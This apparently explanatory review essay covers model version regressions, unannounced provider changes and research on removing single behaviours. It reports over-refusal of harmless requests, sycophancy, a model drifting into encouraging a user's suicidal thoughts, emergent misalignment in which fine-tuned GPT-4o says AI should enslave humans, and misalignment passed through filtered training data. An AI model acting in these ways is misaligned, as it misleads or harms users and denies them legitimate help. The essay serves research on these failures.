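*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tests for regressions in a task from search-engine research, in which a model reads a query and a passage and grades the passage's relevance from 0 to 3. The study gave successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama models the same instructions and compared their grades with human grades from 2019 and 2020.

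The move from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini caused the largest disruption among the GPT models. With a prompt that asked directly for a grade, agreement with the human graders fell from 55.8% to 35.6% on the 2019 data and from 60.3% to 38.7% on the 2020 data. Yu and colleagues report a regression rate of 28.0% and describe it as a share of the old model's correct grades, but it must be a share of all grades, because the fall in agreement alone means that more than a third of the correct grades were lost. On that basis, GPT-5 mini gave the wrong grade in nearly half of the cases that GPT-4o mini had graded correctly.

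Many of the new grades were probably only one step away from the human grade, which still counts as an error here. With a second prompt, GPT-5 mini agreed with people more often than GPT-4o mini had, so it was not simply a worse model. That prompt had the model rate how well the passage answered a list of questions, and the grade was worked out from those ratings. A developer who switched models would have seen a serious failure with the first prompt but a modest improvement with the second.

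Smaller updates caused fewer regressions. Moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash produced them in only 2.3% of cases with the direct prompt. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite clearly improved on version 3.1 in how often it agreed with people, but it still got 5.7% of cases wrong that the older version had graded correctly.

A provider may truthfully report that a safety update has made its model safer and more accurate on average, even though the model now fails at the one task a particular customer bought it for.

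Some researchers try to train new models to keep the old model's correct answers. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) instead tries to predict which answers an update will make worse, so that a product can send those requests to a person or back to the old model. It examines six updates of small open models on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming.

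No warning sign worked everywhere. For multiple-choice questions, the best was low confidence in the new model's answer. On one large test it scored 0.82 to 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but only among questions the old model was known to have answered correctly. A working product doesn't have that information, and without it the score fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. For programming, comparing how the two models rated the same answer was more often useful.

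Sheng and Lu also simulated a product that sent the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model. Of the three cases they highlight, only one showed a clear gain, of 1.8 percentage points (about three problems) on a test of 164 programming problems. In the other two, the old model's mistakes largely cancelled out the benefit.

The method would be hard to use with a commercial model. Several of its signals depend on internal data that providers do not share, and it needs the old model as a fallback, which is no longer possible once the provider retires that model.

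### Changes that customers cannot see

A provider can also change a model, its hidden instructions or the filters around it without telling customers. This is often the quickest way to stop an unsafe behaviour, since it needs no notice and no new model name, but it can break a product even when the developer has done everything right.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine model providers publish about such changes. Eight kept a public record of releases, but these records mostly covered new models and prices. Only two of the nine specifically marked changes relevant to safety.

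The study measures what providers disclose, not how often they make unannounced changes, which outsiders can hardly count. One researcher did the scoring and the other checked the evidence. Still, two out of nine is a poor result, because customers need this information to tell a safety fix from a fault.

Describing a safety fix could help people attack systems that do not have it yet, so a provider may have a good reason to withhold the details. Software companies usually publish them after a delay, and model providers could do the same.

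Model names offer applications limited protection against changes to the model. DeepSeek kept the name `deepseek-chat` through ten documented releases in 19 months. All nine providers offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a central list showing which version each general name currently referred to. None of the seven providers with a consumer chatbot disclosed exactly which version it used.

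This also makes safety claims hard to check. Seven of the nine providers published numerical results from safety tests, but Abraham and Bucknall found none that let an outsider confirm that the model answering a request was the one tested. Anthropic came closest, by stating that it had tested the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7. Customers can run their own tests, but six providers' terms banned benchmarking or might discourage it. If a provider announces that it has removed an unsafe behaviour, customers mostly have to trust the announcement.

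It is technically possible to give customers better evidence of whether a model has changed. Replicate, a company that runs models for others, identifies each version by a code calculated from its contents, so a customer who records the code can later confirm that the version is identical. Model developers might not want to go that far, but they could at least publish the date and purpose of each change to a filter.

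### Hosted models and downloaded weights

A provider can switch off a hosted model for all its own customers at once, but copies hosted elsewhere may remain available. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Customers who needed more time could have used Bedrock, and so could anyone who wanted a behaviour that Anthropic had since corrected.

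Retirement can be reversed, as it was when OpenAI brought back GPT-4o. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models and hopes to offer them again some day. It says it retires models to free computing capacity for new ones, and acknowledges that retirement is a loss to researchers and to people who value a particular model.

Once a company has published a model's weights, people can keep the original on their own computers for as long as they like. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, and other companies, including Together AI and Groq, run the model for their own customers. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but it could not make anyone use it. This is a strong argument for downloaded weights if a business needs a stable product, but it also means that a version with an unsafe behaviour will probably remain in use for years, as pickle files have.

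Companies that run downloaded models for others could refuse to offer an unsafe version, which would affect many users who never handle the weights themselves. But these companies do not all run the same model in the same way. Together AI states the numerical precision of the gpt-oss-120b weights it runs, which can affect the replies, and Groq does not. A correction that works on one service would need testing on the others.

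The providers in Kim's study withdrew whole models, so customers lost everything those models did. They did so mostly for ordinary commercial reasons, and never to remove a single unsafe behaviour. The studies of replacements have a similar limit, because a new model differs from the old one in its training data, abilities and usual behaviour at once. Figures from both kinds of study are a reasonable guide to what customers would face if a provider replaced a model to remove an unsafe behaviour, but they cannot show how much would break if the provider kept the model and changed only that behaviour.

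## Experiments on removing one behaviour from a model while keeping the rest

The A20 gate controlled one address bit, and the processor could do everything else without it. A language model has no separate part for sycophancy. All its behaviours come from the same weights, so training that changes one behaviour may change others. OpenAI dealt with GPT-4o by withdrawing the whole model. Researchers have been testing, mostly on smaller models, whether a developer can reduce one trait without changing the others.

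### Warmth and accuracy

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to sound friendlier and checked whether they stayed as accurate. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations more warmly, telling it to keep the meaning and the facts. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open models on the new replies. Before and after fine-tuning, each model answered questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

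The warm models made more errors than the originals on all four tests, with increases ranging from 4.9 percentage points (general knowledge) to 8.6 (medicine). Ibrahim and colleagues give a range of 10 to 30 points in their summary, but the average increase was 7.4. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. It grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question, so the warm models were also more sycophantic.

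Fine-tuning can damage a model regardless of what it teaches, so as a check the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. All but the smallest kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a provider that ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

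Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, blame the training conversations more than the warm tone. They collected 15,870 conversations from the same public source and fine-tuned three small models on two versions of them, one with warm replies and one with ChatGPT's original replies. The original replies often did as much damage as the warm ones. For example, a DeepSeek model's mathematics score fell from 0.82 to 0.59 with warm replies and to 0.55 with the original ones.

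When Shi and colleagues used training examples that resembled the test questions, warm training lowered most scores much less. It still lowered all three models' scores on a test of honesty under pressure, in one case from 0.50 to 0.27. Every model scored better on honesty when the training matched the tone to the subject than when it was uniformly warm. This part of their evidence supports Ibrahim and colleagues.

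The two teams' control experiments gave different results, perhaps because Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations and only small models, which fine-tuning seems to damage more easily. Shi and colleagues' criticism is a good reason to doubt that warmth caused all the errors in small models. It is less convincing for larger models, because training them to be cold on the same conversations did little harm.

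Neither study shows that a less sycophantic model has to be colder. Ibrahim and colleagues made models warmer and found that sycophancy rose, whereas a provider in OpenAI's position would want to remove sycophancy and keep the warmth. Ibrahim's team suggests training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, but did not test this.

### Emergent misalignment

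In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests. The paper expands on work they first released in February 2025. Every reply in the training data contained a security flaw and did not mention it. After training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. As a side effect, it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It did so 20% of the time on eight selected questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was about 50%. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

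No similar effect appeared after training on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. The researchers suspect that the apparent intention behind the code matters more than the code itself.

They also compared the insecure-code models with models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The compliant models did not become broadly malicious, and the insecure-code models usually still refused harmful requests. It is hard to predict which behaviours a change will affect, since most people would have guessed that refusing dangerous requests and not advocating human enslavement went together.

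The 20% figure depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley's team picked the eight questions because they produced interesting answers, and that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o with 240 new prompts. Among 12 open models, however, only the two largest instruction-trained ones showed it in both training runs, and three others showed it in one.

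In these experiments, models usually learned the coding task before they became misaligned. One DeepSeek model had learned at least 93% of the task after 8 of the 40 training steps, with no measurable misalignment. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned.

Other researchers are less optimistic about stopping early. Betley and colleagues followed a 32-billion-weight Qwen model through training and concluded that the two kinds of learning were too entangled for this to work. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that none of the attempted changes to the learning schedule produced a model that behaved clearly better and had learned the task equally well. Stopping early is easy to try, but a developer would have to test each model to find out whether it worked.

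Repairing a misaligned model may also be harder than earlier studies suggested. Those studies reported that a little training on good examples quickly reverses the damage. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly misaligned and realigned models, and found that most of the rapid recovery disappeared once they accounted for differences in reply length.

Betley's team trained a model on code alone and changed its answers about politics and personal advice. A provider that trains a model to stop doing something unsafe has little reason to expect this particular result, because it will not use malicious examples. But if the training did affect unrelated topics, a test confined to the behaviour the provider meant to change would not detect it.

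### Persona vectors

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues, including researchers at Anthropic, introduced persona vectors, a more direct way to adjust a trait such as sycophancy. The method uses a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer calculates as the model processes text.

The developer starts with a description of a trait, such as sycophancy. An automated procedure uses it to obtain two sets of replies from the model, one that shows the trait and one that shows its opposite, and discards replies that don't fit their set. The developer then averages the activations for each set and subtracts the second average from the first. The difference, called the persona vector, represents the direction in which the activations move as the model shows more of the trait.

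There are two ways to use the vector. The first leaves the weights alone and corrects the activations each time the model writes a token:

corrected activations = activations − strength × vector

The second method is for fine-tuning on data that might make the model sycophantic. The developer adds the vector during training and removes it afterwards. Training changes the weights only as much as is needed to imitate the data, so if the added vector already makes the model sycophantic, training doesn't have to change the weights as much in that direction.

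Two of the method's developers recommend using it during training because this preserves scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested for other effects in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three models on data meant to make them sycophantic, which raised their sycophancy scores to at least 89%. They then repeated the training with the vector added at various strengths. The table shows the results at the highest strength. In the last two columns, the first figure is for training without the vector.

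| Model | Sycophancy score with the vector | Successful attacks on HarmBench | Unsafe XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% | 8.5% → about 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.8% | 20% → 14% | Rose slightly |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.4% | 48% → 48% | 42% → 59% |

The vector prevented much of the sycophancy in one model and little in the largest. MMLU scores varied by no more than 2.1 points as the vector's strength changed, and the replies stayed coherent. But the two safety tests, HarmBench and XSTest, gave conflicting results on whether the models had become safer, so a provider that relied on only one could have reached the wrong conclusion.

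A vector for hallucination had a larger side effect. It cut successful attacks on one Qwen model from 72.3% to 4.4%, while the hallucination score stayed above 70%. It therefore changed the model's refusals far more than it changed hallucination. Much of this effect may have come from restoring refusals that fine-tuning on the hallucination data had weakened. Tang and colleagues also tested refusals only on unsafe requests, so the model may have started refusing harmless ones too.

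The results do not show whether the vector works better during use or during training. Subtracting it during use brought sycophancy below 6% in all three models, and the text remained coherent. But this test used the original models, which were much less sycophantic to begin with, and did not measure MMLU. Each result also comes from a single run.

Adding a vector during training keeps a model from acquiring a trait, which might have helped OpenAI before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Once a model is in service, its provider can instead subtract the vector without retraining the model. Customers of a hosted model can do neither, because they have no access to its activations.

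A developer may be able to reduce sycophancy without a vector made for that purpose. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered two models with ready-made vectors for critical roles such as a skeptic or a judge. On average, these vectors achieved 68% of the reduction in measured sycophancy that a purpose-built vector achieved in Gemma 2 27B, and 98% in Qwen 3 32B. With the skeptic or judge vector, Qwen still answered all 16 factual test questions correctly, but the researchers did not test general ability. Random vectors of the same strength also made Qwen somewhat less sycophantic, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the model in any direction.

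### Limiting how far a model can drift

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, developed a way to intervene only when a model leaves its normal range. They asked three open models to play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded the activations. For each model, they subtracted the average activation across these characters from the average when the model was acting as its ordinary assistant self. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis, and a model's position on it measures how closely the model is behaving like its usual self.

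Programming questions and practical requests kept the models near the assistant end of the axis. Emotional confessions and questions about the model's own nature tended to move them away from it. In one long conversation, a simulated user in distress grew attached to Llama 3.3 70B, which drifted along the axis and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

To prevent this, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position on the axis. If the model's position is below the minimum, the method adds just enough of the axis to bring it back:

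correction = minimum − current position, or zero if the position is already high enough

If the minimum is 5, a model at 3 is raised by 2 and a model at 7 is left unchanged. Subtracting a persona vector, by contrast, changes every token, including those in harmless replies. The researchers used a large sample of the model's own replies to set the minimum and applied the correction in several neighbouring layers.

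The method reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts designed to make Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B misbehave by giving them a role. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not get worse, and some rose slightly. When the researchers replayed the conversation with the distressed user, Llama still offered support, but it suggested talking to other people and recognised the suicidal messages as a sign of serious distress.

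This is the most encouraging result of its kind, because it reduces the harm that worried GPT-4o's critics and seems to keep some of the support its users wanted. The 60% figure is probably slightly overstated, because the researchers tried many settings and chose the best one using the same kinds of test. The minimum also depends on the language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that values calculated for English do not carry over to other languages.

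Some products also need a model to write in a voice other than its usual one. Lu and colleagues found that requests to write in a particular author's voice moved models away from the assistant end. None of their four ability tests covered fiction or role-play, and the correction might make the characters in a company's interactive stories duller.

### Refusals and safe completions

Safety training can also remove too much. Developers have usually trained models to refuse requests that look dangerous, and a model may then refuse harmless requests that resemble them. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains how OpenAI tried to reduce this problem in GPT-5. In one example, OpenAI's earlier o3 model was given two questions that asked for the same technical details about setting off fireworks. It fully answered the neutrally worded question but refused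 the one that sounded more suspicious, because its training had focused on the intention behind a request rather than on the danger of the answer.

OpenAI's new method, called safe completion, scores the answer instead. During reinforcement learning, each answer gets two scores between 0 and 1, which OpenAI multiplies:

reward = helpfulness × safety

A clearly dangerous answer scores 0 for safety, so it earns nothing however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but not very helpful, so it earns little. A general answer that leaves out the dangerous details might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and would then earn 0.6, more than either of the others. When the model has to refuse, it can still earn something for helpfulness by explaining why and suggesting alternatives.

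OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, then tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion version was safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on the rest. Its safe answers were slightly more helpful than the other version's on harmless and ambiguous requests. On malicious requests, they scored more than one point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale, mostly because the model offered advice and alternatives instead of only refusing.

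Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's safety rules, compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained answer more helpful in 30%, with the rest tied. GPT-5 beat o3 by similar margins, but those models differ in many other ways.

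This is good evidence that OpenAI could make a model more helpful without making it less safe, but weaker evidence about harmless requests, the kind most legitimate products send. Helpfulness on those requests improved only slightly, and Yuan and colleagues report average helpfulness scores but not how many harmless requests each version refused.

Safe completions could also break products that had adapted to refusals. Suppose a shop's software transfers the customer to a member of staff whenever the model's reply contains a standard apology. A partial answer with no apology would not trigger the transfer, even though the model had become safer and more useful.

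*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a narrower change to a model's activations, intended to add explanations and constructive alternatives to the model's refusals without changing when it refuses.

### Updating a model without losing correct answers

Suppose a developer checks for regressions by testing an old and a new model on 100 cases. The old model is right on 80 and the new one on 85, but the new model gets 6 of the original 80 wrong. It has therefore kept 74 correct answers and gained 11.

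net improvement = 11 gained − 6 lost = 5

The 6 lost cases are regressions. The regression rate is 6% of all cases, or 7.5% of the cases the old model got right, so comparing published rates requires knowing which denominator the researchers used.

In 2019 Gagan Bansal and colleagues examined how regressions affect people who work with AI. A person learns when to trust a system, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. The driver of a partly self-driving car, for example, may rely on it in a situation it no longer handles well. In *Guideline 14*, Microsoft advises designers to avoid new errors on tasks the system used to do well. In 2024 Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues presented MUSCLE, a method of updating language models that is meant to limit regressions.

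Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026) study a different kind of compatibility in image search in *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval*. A search service stores a list of numbers describing each picture. When the service adopts a new model, it usually can't compare the new model's lists with the old ones, so it has to process its whole collection again. For the two models to be compatible, the new model's description of a cat must be at least as close to the stored descriptions of cats as the old model's would be, and at least as far from those of dogs.

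Many earlier methods train the new model to match the old one so that a service can keep its stored descriptions, but this often makes the new model less accurate than one trained without that constraint. Ricci and colleagues avoid this training by building the descriptions from the scores that each model gives to a shared list of categories. Their method also lets a service keep its stored descriptions, but it does not identify which of the old model's behaviours a chatbot's developer should keep.

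Another approach is to copy parts of the old model into the new one. Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Beyond Learning* with Microsoft's small Phi-3 and Phi-3.5 models. With replies limited to 128 tokens, the older model solved 30% of a set of mathematics problems and the newer one solved 16%. Copying 64 of the older model's components into the newer one raised its score to 26%.

The test had only 50 problems, so the improvement was just five more correct answers, and the researchers used the same problems to choose the best of several settings. With replies of up to 512 tokens, the newer model did better than the older one, 40% to 36%, so it may simply have needed more room to finish its answers. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a developer can restore a lost ability by transplanting it.

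### Which old answers should survive?

Preserving every answer of an unsafe model would leave it just as unsafe. Methods for preventing regressions try to keep only the answers that were right, so the result depends on who decides which answers were right. If a provider used thumbs-up ratings, as OpenAI did when it trained the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, some flattering answers would count as right. In the example of 100 cases, perhaps 4 of the 6 lost answers had been counted as right only because they agreed with the user. The update would be meant to remove those 4, so only the other 2 would be regressions.

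If a provider removes an old model's sycophantic answers and trains a new model on the rest, the new model might still pick up some of the old one's faults. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in *Nature* in April 2026, describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code to make it misaligned, then had it write sequences of numbers. They deleted any sequence that contained a number with unpleasant associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned.

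### No tests on working products

None of these researchers changed one behaviour in a model and then counted how many real products stopped working. Most reported averages from general tests, which can hide regressions.

General tests also miss much of what products depend on, such as the format of a reply or the way an agent uses its tools. Better tests exist, such as Tursio's 110 questions from its customers' work. Researchers could collect sets like this from many companies, run them on an open model with and without a persona vector, and count the regressions. Providers could do the same with their own models before release, and they also know which requests customers send.

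The effect on people who depend on a model for company would be harder to measure. Lu and colleagues sent the corrected model the same messages the simulated user had written to the original, even where the model's replies had changed. Their experiment cannot show how a real person would have answered the new replies, or whether someone attached to the old model would have wanted to keep talking to the corrected one.
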